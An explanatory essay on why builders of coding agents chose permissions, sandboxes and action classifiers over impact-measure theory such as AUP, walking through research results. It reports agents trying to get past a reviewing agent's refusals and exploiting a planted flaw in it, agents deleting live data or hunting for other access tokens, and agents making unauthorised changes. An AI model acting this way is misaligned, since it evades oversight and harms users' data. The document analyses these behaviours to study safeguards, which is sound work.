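Written rules account for much of the practical difference. A blocker trained only on examples needs a new set for every kind of catastrophe, which is why the labour became impossible. A language model has already learned what deleting a database means, so Anthropic could describe a dangerous action in a sentence.

The weakness that Saunders and his colleagues found has also reappeared in a new form. An agent in training can find a blocker's blind spots by trial and error, but a language model can also look for them deliberately. OpenAI tested how its models respond when Auto-review, the second agent that checks Codex's requests, refuses an action. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a flaw that OpenAI had deliberately introduced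 into the reviewer's configuration. Astra made no attempts to get past a refusal.

An incomplete trail connects the 2017 experiment to OpenAI. Saunders later worked there and was the first author of a 2022 paper on self-criticism. Shavit and colleagues cited that paper when they proposed using a second model to monitor an agent's actions, as Auto-review now does.

This is the strongest evidence that safe exploration contributed to a shipped safeguard, but two of the links are weak. The 2022 paper is about finding flaws in written answers and involves no agent whose actions need blocking, and the white paper cites it without mentioning *Trial without Error*. No similar chain of citations leads to Anthropic's classifier, and its designers had an obvious reason to invent one themselves, because people were approving actions without reading them and a model could read them instead. Auto-review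 may descend from safe exploration research, but Anthropic probably developed auto mode independently.

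## Why did agent builders not use impact measures?

AUP would probably penalise several of the actions that auto mode blocks, so agent builders had some reason to be interested in it. But they would have needed a lot of information before it could protect even one branch.

### The penalty for deleting one branch

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent considers deleting a branch on the shared server that holds the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work. AUP compares how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals after deleting the branch with how well it could after waiting. The values below are illustrative and assume the designer has chosen three such goals.

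| Auxiliary goal | Value if the agent waits | Value after the deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship the release | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Recover a colleague's work | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Keep the repository tidy | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 18 | 10 |

The changes add up to 10. Dividing by 24, the total value of waiting, gives a scaled penalty of 0.42. Multiplying that by λ, which is 0.67 by default, gives a final penalty of 0.28 for the deletion. If removing an old branch earns a reward of 0.2, the agent does better to wait.

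If the designer never thought of the colleague and so left out that goal, the penalty is 2/16, or 0.13. This lowers the agent's reward by only 0.08, so the agent deletes the branch, even though the command and the harm are the same as before. The remaining penalty comes entirely from the tidier repository, which the user asked for. AUP counts any change in the agent's abilities, so it penalises improvements too.

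Adding goals can be as harmful as leaving one out. If the designer keeps the original three and adds three more, each worth 10 whether or not the branch exists, the penalty falls to 10/54, or 0.19. The agent then loses only 0.12 by deleting the branch, so it deletes it again. The designer could raise λ to compensate, but only after noticing the problem.

If the colleague had already merged the branch into the main code, deleting it would leave the value of recovering the work at 8. The formula would then give a penalty of 2/24, or 0.08, and the agent would go ahead, as most programmers would want. But to assign that 8, the agent has to know that the work exists somewhere else, and once it knows that, the rest of the calculation adds little.

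### Q-values for a real computer

The values in the table are assumptions. A Q-value is calculated as if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, so the value of recovering the colleague's work depends on everything a very resourceful agent could try. It might find a backup, ask the company that hosts the repository, or copy the files from the colleague's laptop. The 0 in the table means that all of these would fail.

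*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists the need to compute these values for every auxiliary goal as one of AUP's main limitations. It also points out that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will still do harm.

Agents in the small gridworlds could learn Q-values by trial and error. *QLASS* (2025), which presents a method for helping language-model agents choose their next step, explains why this works badly for them. Some reinforcement learning agents play Atari games with 18 possible actions, but a language model can produce any text. Random text rarely achieves anything, so the agent would get almost no reward to learn from. *QLASS* instead starts from a language model that already has some knowledge of the world and trains it to estimate Q-values. It is therefore possible to estimate Q-values for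 language-model agents, but these estimates describe how well the agent will do at its own task, while AUP needs them for goals that nobody has asked the agent to pursue.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) comes closer to what AUP would require. Its method saves the state of an environment, tries different kinds of action from that point and compares the results. A separate controller learns from these trials to predict how valuable each kind of action will be, including one that makes a permanent change. The method also accounts for the chance that the environment will accept an irreversible action without the required authorisation. However, it assumes that the agent behaves as usual after the action, which is easier to simulate than the best possible behaviour. It also needs to return to the saved state before each trial, which a developer can do in a test environment but not when the action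 deletes a colleague's real branch.

Empowerment, an agent's influence over future states, is related to impact but easier to measure. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had considered penalising it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, approximated it from records of agents' text interactions in games and in realistic web and tool-use environments. They used it to evaluate the agents' capabilities and found that it rose with average task performance, so penalising it might make an agent worse at its tasks.

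A rule that makes the server refuse all branch deletions needs none of these estimates. Because the rule applies to merged and unmerged branches alike, it will sometimes block a harmless deletion, and somebody with the right permissions will have to delete the branch instead. That is much less work than building a reliable model of how every action affects a set of goals.

Language models offer another shortcut, because they have already learned from text what deletion means. For comparison, *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, includes a simple prompt that gives a language model a tool's name and inputs and asks it to answer in one word, "reversible" or "irreversible". The prompt needs no auxiliary goals, Q-values or λ. The model may still answer wrongly, especially if it has no information about whether a backup exists, but an AUP agent without that information would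 have the wrong Q-values too.

### The objections of 2019

Researchers had doubts about impact measures before coding agents existed. In 2019, a grant-maker named Habryka recommended funding Turner's research but wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Turner asked on LessWrong why people were so pessimistic. He had already listed several possible reasons, including that competition encourages people to cut corners on safety measures, particularly those that require extra computing power or development time.

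#### Irrelevant physical detail

Krakovna, who had led the work on relative reachability, worried most that changes nobody cares about would dominate an impact measure in the real world, since every action moves air and gives off heat. She argued that most randomly chosen auxiliary goals would reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

She suggested some partial remedies. An agent that can't perceive air molecules will treat all their arrangements as the same, though it might also miss a poisonous gas. The designer could instead choose goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, which in the branch example would mean remembering to include the colleague.

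Turner replied that the version of AUP he had proposed for the real world defined goals over what the agent observes, not over physical states. He expected even random goals to be useful because some things, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. A large change in the agent's power would therefore affect its ability to achieve many goals at once.

This reply applies better to an agent that takes over a data centre than to one that deletes a branch. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, noted that AUP would penalise gains in power more heavily than ordinary irreversible actions. Relative reachability would penalise painting a wall much more than AUP would. Deleting a colleague's branch is more like painting a wall than gaining power, since it barely affects what the agent can do next. Random goals might therefore protect people from an agent that seizes control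 of the server without protecting the branch.

#### Human values

Daniel Filan suspected that an impact measure would work only if it described the world in nearly the terms people use to value it. Supplying those terms might take as much human input as teaching the AI people's values directly, and an AI that had learned those values would not need an impact measure.

Krakovna agreed that a useful impact measure would probably have to draw on human values to some extent, but thought this was acceptable as long as designing the measure was easier than teaching an AI everything people want. She pointed to a method that learns what people care about by examining the state of the world before the agent acts. For instance, if a vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over.

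Later developments fit Filan's argument fairly well. Language models learned many human concepts from text, including "backup" and "someone else's work", without anyone listing them for an impact measure. Companies could then write rules in those terms and have a model apply them.

#### Butterfly effects

Taking a different route to work can change whom a person meets, and eventually which children are born. Krakovna observed that, taken literally, this means there are no low-impact actions. People deal with this by holding themselves responsible only for effects they could easily have predicted. An AI that followed the same rule might deliberately cause harm through effects the impact measure ignored. She thought the easiest way to prevent this was to limit the AI's ability to predict consequences, which would also make it less useful.

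Krakovna was less worried about the fact that every action, even doing nothing, leads to a different world. An agent can't return to exactly the same state, but it can preserve options, such as having an intact vase. For this to work, the auxiliary goals have to be about things like vases rather than air molecules.

For coding agents, this objection is weaker than the others. The immediate effects of a Git command are predictable, and the important effects of deleting a branch are mostly on the server. An agent that sends emails or moves money is harder to analyse because its actions affect people.

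#### Safety against usefulness

Abram Demski objected to giving people a slider between "safety" and "capability" and hoping they would choose safety. Shah doubted that an impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. He thought researchers had concentrated on the first two aims and would eventually have to deal with the third.

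The branch example has the same problem on a small scale. A high enough λ would prevent the deletion even if the colleague's goal were missing, because the tidier repository alone produces some penalty, but then the agent would not tidy anything.

Several of these objections concerned much more powerful AI. Paul Christiano, for example, expected the most likely disaster to be a gradual loss of human control as AI made the world more complicated, and he did not see how limiting the impact of one system would prevent it. That is a serious objection to impact measures as a solution to AI alignment, but it doesn't affect whether one could stop an agent from deleting a code branch. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* makes a related point, that some critics faulted the measures for failing to solve problems they were never meant to solve.

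### Design problems in 2021

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans found unsolved problems with the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight of the penalty.

Their clearest example is an AI that runs a chemical plant. Its reward depends on the plant's output, with a penalty for the total mass of waste. If one reaction produces a little waste that is mostly toxic and another produces more waste that is harmless, the penalty favours the toxic reaction. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the toxic waste. The designer has to tell the AI which kinds of waste matter. The same is true of the branch, where losing somebody's work matters far more than the number of files changed.

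AUP can include such distinctions, since the designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect them. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that this brings back the original difficulty, because the auxiliary goals then have to cover everything that matters. They also worried about losing good side effects. If the plant's AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while it worked, an impact measure would discourage it from doing so.

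Choosing λ is difficult even when the measure is sound. A designer might start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it step by step until the agent becomes useful. But the range of values that are both safe and useful can be very narrow, so one step could take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. That would be a nuisance on a test copy of a repository, but on a live system the designer might discover the right value only after the agent had done damage.

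Delayed effects cause another problem, because AUP's simulations have the agent do nothing after the action being evaluated. Lindner and colleagues compared this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. A coding agent might rename a branch on the server by deleting the old name and then uploading the same work under a new one. If the simulation stops the agent after the deletion, the harmless rename looks like a serious loss.

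Lindner and colleagues also discussed environments that react strongly to small changes. In these environments, an agent that can predict consequences in great detail will find that almost everything it does has a large effect, so an impact penalty may discourage it from acting at all. Yet the agent needs good predictions to avoid side effects. The researchers thought better predictions would need to come with a more intelligent impact measure, and they did not want to make agents worse at predicting.

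Doing nothing is less of a problem for a coding agent than for a moving car, because the agent can usually stop without harming anything. An agent halfway through migrating a database might be an exception.

Still, Lindner and colleagues considered impact measures promising. They suggested treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. An agent could then use a rough measure to decide when to ask, and leave a person to judge whether the change was good. This would work much like a confirmation prompt that appears when the impact score is high.

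### What Turner and Krakovna concluded

The researchers behind AUP and relative reachability both became sceptical of their own approach. In a 2022 essay about his doctorate, Turner called AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He was still pleased with its results in complicated environments, but wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier.

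Krakovna, by then a research scientist at DeepMind, replied in 2022 that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and that she had moved on too. Deconfusion means clearing up muddled concepts. In the forum post *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, the author likewise did not expect impact measures to solve alignment but thought that understanding impact better could be extremely helpful. For example, it might help researchers check whether they had separated the part of a model that finds solutions from the part that contains its objective.

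In October 2024, Turner wrote that the work on impact measures had "not yet mattered" for AGI. Between 2018 and 2021, he had expected a longer path through robotics and reinforcement learning, but models had instead learned language and general concepts. He now found it quaint to worry about a robot that breaks vases to clean the floor as fast as possible. A robot with a language model would know that its owner didn't want vases broken, though it might still break one by misjudging the effects of its actions.

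He wanted agents to check with him before doing anything with a large impact, and thought AUP, combined with a language model trained to estimate values, might teach them to. He then considered a simpler possibility: "Or maybe you just ask the llm agent to check in with you".

Asking agents to avoid destructive actions has sometimes worked, but less reliably than Turner's simpler possibility would require. A written policy stopped GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive actions in OpenAI's tests, but the agents at Replit and PocketOS deleted live data despite written instructions.

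These judgements carry some weight because both researchers had good reason to defend their work. It is also unlikely that the whole industry overlooked the theory, since Krakovna worked at DeepMind throughout this period and Turner was there by November 2023. But both researchers were mainly assessing whether impact measures could align AGI. A method that fails at that could still be useful for the much easier task of stopping an agent from deleting the wrong files.

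### Wrong theory, different system or cheaper tools?

At least three things could explain why agent builders passed over impact measures: the theory was wrong, it addressed a different kind of system, or easier tools were available. Anthropic and OpenAI don't discuss the choice in their accounts of their safeguards, so readers can only infer their reasons.

The argument that the theory was wrong rests on faults that would remain even if the agent had perfect information. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for tidying a repository even when the user has asked it to. Neither AUP nor relative reachability accounts for permission, so an agent that followed either exactly still could not determine from it what its user had authorised.

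But much of the theory was right. When the colleague's goal is included, AUP protects the unfinished branch and allows the merged one to be deleted. Researchers also described the interference problem years before OpenAI's Codex models started reverting their users' edits. The penalties measured something important, even though they were a poor guide to everything people want from an agent.

The difference between the systems explains more. The gridworld agents started with no knowledge of vases, crates or people, and the reward was their only information about what anyone wanted, so a general penalty had to substitute for common sense. A language-model agent starts with a good deal of common sense, and its developer can correct it in ordinary language. It can also run thousands of different commands, in an environment whose possible states nobody can list completely. Impact measures therefore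 required information that is hard to get on a real computer, and they provided a kind of caution that the model partly had already.

This explanation has limits too, because companies still use reinforcement learning to train their agents, and a reward for finishing a task can still encourage an agent to ignore whatever the reward leaves out. Turner expected language models to do damage mostly by mispredicting. But when the agent in Anthropic's incident log searched for other access tokens after a login error, it was trying to finish its task by means nobody had approved, and it had not obviously mispredicted anything. Its behavior was fairly close to the problem impact measures were designed for, even though the agent was a very different kind of system.

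The most convincing explanation is that agent builders already had tools that were easier to use. This would explain their choice even if the theory behind impact measures were correct and fitted language-model agents well. A company could block a deletion with existing permissions, restore files with Git and confine commands with a sandbox that the operating system already supported, so it had no reason to start with a method that required Q-values.

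The easier option is sometimes just a label. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as "read-only" or "destructive". The provider labels the tool once, and every agent that uses it can take the label into account. But the label is the same whether the agent is deleting an abandoned branch or a valuable one, and it is only advisory under the standard, so a careless or dishonest provider could make it useless. The same paper describes Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a written policy and grants only the privileges the call needs. Unlike a label, this check can stop the agent from deleting a branch, and it doesn't require an estimate of the branch's value.

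## Where do the engineering safeguards fall short, and can the theory help?

Agent builders had good reasons to prefer permissions, backups and sandboxes to impact measures, but the tools they preferred don't prevent all lasting damage. A rollback can't undo effects outside the system it restores. Nobody can write a rule for every harmful action in advance, and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that are each allowed.

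### Effects outside the restored system

If an agent emails a customer and then returns to a checkpoint, the customer still has the email. *Revisable by Design* explains this by separating the agent's context from the state of the world. A program can always restore the context by cutting text from the end, but whether it can restore the world depends on what the agent did.

There is little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 included any rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it took, after stored information was corrupted.

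The 27 works cover three abilities: correcting a stored fact, compensating for a partly completed task, and, most rarely, undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The survey counts research, so it doesn't show how many products have checkpoints, and Ding and colleagues describe their figures as estimates. But they searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so they are less likely to have missed a large body of it.

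A rollback can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a tool created a database table and someone else added a row to it. The rollback then deleted the table along with the new row, so the database looked exactly as it had at the start.

Researchers designed impact measures to discourage such effects before they happen. Relative reachability would penalise sending the email because, once the customer has read it, the agent can't return to a state where they haven't. The theory also explains what went wrong with the database. The starting-state and inaction baselines would both allow the agent to delete the table, since without the agent there would have been no table and no row. The stepwise baseline compares deleting the table with leaving it alone, so it would count the lost row. The rollback was a form of offsetting, which the stepwise baseline discourages.

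### Actions that no rule anticipated

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that few people would think to forbid. A user asks an agent to write a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without adding the same text again if someone runs it twice. The agent meets this last requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file is correct, so the task looks like a success.

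To build their test, the researchers started with 200 ordinary programming tasks. One model made small changes to the wording until another model completed the task and also caused a particular kind of harm. The researchers kept the 150 best examples and gave them to four newer agents, which completed 95% of the tasks but only 37% without the harm. These tasks had already led at least one model to cause harm, so the figures don't show how often agents cause harm in everyday use. Human reviewers judged only 21 of 25 sampled tasks to be valid.

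*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks that contained traps but were not chosen because they had caused failures. In 15.2% of runs, the agent changed something the user had not authorised. Ambiguous requests were the most dangerous. For example, a user asked the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice had sent two with that subject. The agent's instructions told it to ask the user in such cases. Across the ambiguous tasks, agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time.

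Training has not closed this gap either. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes small models that learned to ask before using destructive tools. This habit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools, because models trained without labels for tools' effects tied it to particular tool names.

Impact measures were a direct response to this problem. A general penalty would discourage an agent from deleting a file that has no other copy, even if nobody had thought of that file. But relative reachability might allow the agent to empty the second file, since it could copy the text back from the merged one. The measure would not help with Alice's emails, because forwarding the right one is as irreversible as forwarding the wrong one.

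Both studies measured what models do without an action classifier checking them, so they don't show how much of this harm a classifier would miss.

### Harm from a series of permitted steps

An agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and to send messages can leak the file by reading it and then sending its contents in a message. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, but acknowledges that these ratings miss tools that are dangerous only in combination.

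Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had tried to mislead an agent. In 29 of them, they could link the attack to a specific action. A rule that required approval for every change would have stopped 18 of these actions. A guard that also required approval to send anything out once the agent had read any data would have stopped all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, this guard would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. However, all 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out.

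Harm can also build up over weeks. Ding and colleagues describe research on how routine interactions can gradually lead an agent to ask for confirmation less often and do more without permission.

The theory only partly covers this gap. An impact measure scores the situation that results from an action, so the penalty for sending a message could be higher once the agent has read a secret, but only if the designer includes who knows what in the description of the world. Gradual change is harder to handle. AUP would give an agent a small penalty each time it gained another permission, and these penalties would add up. But if each permission is worth more to the agent than its penalty, the agent still benefits from gaining all of them.

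### AUP without Q-values

Tests of AUP on language-model agents appear to be rare. Overman and Bayati adapted it for such agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means using people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

At each step, the agent considers several possible actions and gives each a score for usefulness. One of them is always a cautious default, such as asking the user. A group of overseers then scores the same actions. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a hand-written check or anything else that produces a number. The method adds up how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the default:

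penalty = Σ |overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for the default|

The agent takes the action with the highest value of:

usefulness − λ × penalty

Suppose three overseers score an agent's options for cleaning up old branches, giving higher scores to actions that look safer. The scores are illustrative.

| Action | Usefulness | Overseers' scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user (the default) | 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
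| Delete old local branches | 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Delete old branches on the server | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.9 |

With λ at 0, the agent ignores the overseers and deletes the branches on the server. With λ at 0.5, the three options are worth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.45, so the agent deletes only the local branches. With λ at 2, asking the user is best.

The penalty has the same form as AUP's, but its scores are overseers' opinions of the action rather than Q-values, which estimate what the agent could still achieve. A language model can easily give such an opinion, but the penalty then measures impact only if the overseers happen to judge impact.

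Overman and Bayati also kept AUP's practice of penalising an action whether it scores higher or lower than the default. This discouraged AUP agents from disabling their off-switches, but when the scores represent safety, it also penalises actions that look safer than the default.

### Adjusting caution from experience

Instead of fixing λ in advance, Overman and Bayati adjust it after every action, using a rule from conformal decision theory, a branch of statistics that aims to control how often decisions go wrong:

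new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm is usually 1 if the action did damage and 0 if it did not. The user chooses α, the acceptable rate of harm, and η scales each adjustment to λ. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action.

The researchers proved a limit on the average rate of harm:

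average harm ≤ α + ((safe λ − starting λ) / η + 1) / number of actions

The "safe λ" is the value of λ at which the agent always chooses the default. If the safe λ is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11 divided by the number of actions. So with a 5% target, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. This limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

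The proof requires that the default action be harmless and that at least one overseer score every other action differently from it. The system must also learn after each action whether that action caused harm, although a weaker version of the result allows delays and random errors in this feedback.

The guarantee holds even if the overseers are bad at recognising harm. If their scores were almost random, each harmful action would still raise λ, and eventually the agent would meet the target by choosing the default most of the time, which would make it less useful.

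A more serious limitation for irreversible actions is that the method becomes cautious only after something has gone wrong. A 5% target also permits one disaster in every 20 actions. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions.

### How well the calibrated method worked

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A coding agent proposed three fixes for each problem. The most thorough fix had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers had told the agent to hide. The least thorough fix, which served as the default, never contained a planted flaw. Ten overseers, running on a weaker model than the agent, reviewed the fixes.

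| Setting | Flawed fix chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, but the overseers seem to have added little. An agent could ignore them, use the most thorough fix for one in 11 problems, chosen at random, and use the default for the rest. Based on the table's figures, it would choose a flawed fix 5% of the time and solve about 13.5% of the problems. The calibrated method solved 14.3%, a difference of two or three problems out of 300.

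Adjusting λ helped more when conditions changed. The researchers compared their method with a majority vote among the overseers that also adjusted its standards over time. The two did about equally well in stable conditions. When the share of proposals with planted flaws jumped from 20% to 80%, the vote let through 18.2% and the calibrated method 6.1%, against a target of 5%. This advantage probably came from the statistics rather than from AUP.

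They also tried the method on text adventure games in which players can behave unethically. A language model judged which choices were unethical. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, unethical choices fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with a 15% target, and the agent scored about as well as before. With a 5% target, unethical choices fell to 6.2%, but the score fell from 54.0 to 39.5. Always choosing the most ethical option would have scored 35.0.

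The only direct comparison with AUP was in a gridworld where an agent had to cross a field without harming wildlife, which was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The overseers' scores were true Q-values, so both methods had the same penalty and differed only in whether λ could change. In one comparison, the calibrated agent did less harm than the AUP agent in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when it also explored almost twice as much ground. In another comparison, with nearly equal rates of harm, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and the AUP agent 62.

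This is the clearest case of impact-measure theory influencing work on language-model agents. The researchers cite AUP as their inspiration and keep its comparison with a default action. But in the tests with language models, they replaced AUP's measure of impact, and they took the calibration that makes the guarantee possible from another source.

### POLAR: looking for a way back

Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* checks whether the agent could undo it. People first write a list of how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a change, a program searches the list for steps that would reverse it and gives each a score from 0 to 1.

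A step with an exact inverse keeps its full score, which reflects how confident the person who wrote the entry was. Some inverses count only under certain conditions, such as within a time limit. A compensating action loses part of its score for costs like a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions and those with outside effects score 0. The sequence's score is the lowest score of any step, and POLAR blocks the agent if that score is below 0.80.

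If an agent proposed the three steps of Ana's subscription upgrade together, changing her plan might score 1, and charging her card might score 0.86 because the company can refund the charge. Emailing the receipt would score 0, so POLAR would block the upgrade, even though Ana had asked for it and expected a receipt.

*POLAR* cites work on classical planning, safe exploration and sagas, but none on impact measures. Classical planning defines an action as reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the earlier state, and POLAR searches for such a sequence. Research on safe exploration, including *Leave no Trace* and the work of Grinsztajn and his colleagues, treated reversibility as a matter of degree, and POLAR explicitly builds on this idea. Its compensating actions resemble those in sagas. The citations therefore show that POLAR draws on reinforcement learning, but its scores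 come from a hand-written list, not from an agent's experience.

The researchers tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They scored each agent from 0 to 1 on how well it completed its tasks. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Airline, no check | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no check | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
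| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

POLAR improved the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It mostly helped weaker models with airline tasks. In the shop, it often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to. Nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage POLAR prevented.

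The search for a way back may not have caused the improvement either. In another test with Qwen3 8B on airline tasks, the full version raised the score by 0.080, while a version that blocked almost every change raised it by 0.087. An agent that makes many mistakes can do better by acting less often.

### What a theory can contribute

The theory has produced few useful methods so far. The calibrated method solves a few more problems at a given rate of harm, and POLAR has not clearly done better than blocking nearly everything.

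The theory has been better at warning of failures such as interference and offsetting, but these warnings are useful only if builders know about them. Neither Chen and colleagues nor *Task Success Is Not Enough* cites any work on impact measures, although both study the problem those measures were meant to solve.

Even without a formula, the theory can help clarify what "undo" means. It can mean returning to how things were before the agent acted, or removing the agent's effects while keeping everyone else's work. Engineers can use the theory's different baselines to specify which one they want. *Task Success Is Not Enough* subtracts the changes the user authorised from the changes the agent made, a comparison that relative reachability and AUP lack.

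The theory may be most useful for testing agents. VeriHarm-Bench tests whether an agent completes a task and uses a hidden test to check for harm, as DeepMind's gridworlds did, though its designers probably arrived at this independently. Each task checks for only one kind of harm, so it could miss an agent that avoids that harm but deletes something else. An impact measure could check for any large change.

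Many practical objections to impact measures are weaker in a test. A developer can run the same environment with and without the agent, and the run without it provides the inaction baseline. The developer does not need to choose β or λ, because the score stays separate from the agent's reward. Somebody would still have to distinguish harmful changes from trivial ones and from those the task required.

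### The engineer's reply

An engineer could answer that better backups, staged execution and narrower permissions would close the same gaps without this theory. For effects outside the restored system, *Parallax* proposes saving the affected files or data before every destructive change and requiring a person's approval for irreversible outside actions. Staged execution can also delay an outside effect long enough for someone to stop it, as Brown and Patterson's email server did with its failure notices.

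Engineers also have ways to protect other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested a merge procedure that compared the saved file, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept a later change to a different paragraph, but did not attempt a merge when the two edits overlapped. Their guard against combinations of reading and sending is also ordinary engineering, since it only needs a record of what the agent has already done.

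The reply is less convincing for actions that nobody anticipated. Allowing the agent to write only to the first file would have stopped it from emptying the second, but somebody would have had to set that permission for that task. If the agent worked on a copy, the user could inspect the result, but a user who sees a correctly merged file may not check the other one. A backup can restore the text only if someone notices the loss while the backup still exists, and Kiro's checkpoints disappear when the session ends.

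In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of asking for confirmation more often reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The theory does not yet offer a way to avoid this trade-off. The calibrated method can stop the agent from emptying the file only if its overseers react to the change, and POLAR can do so only if somebody has described the tool correctly.
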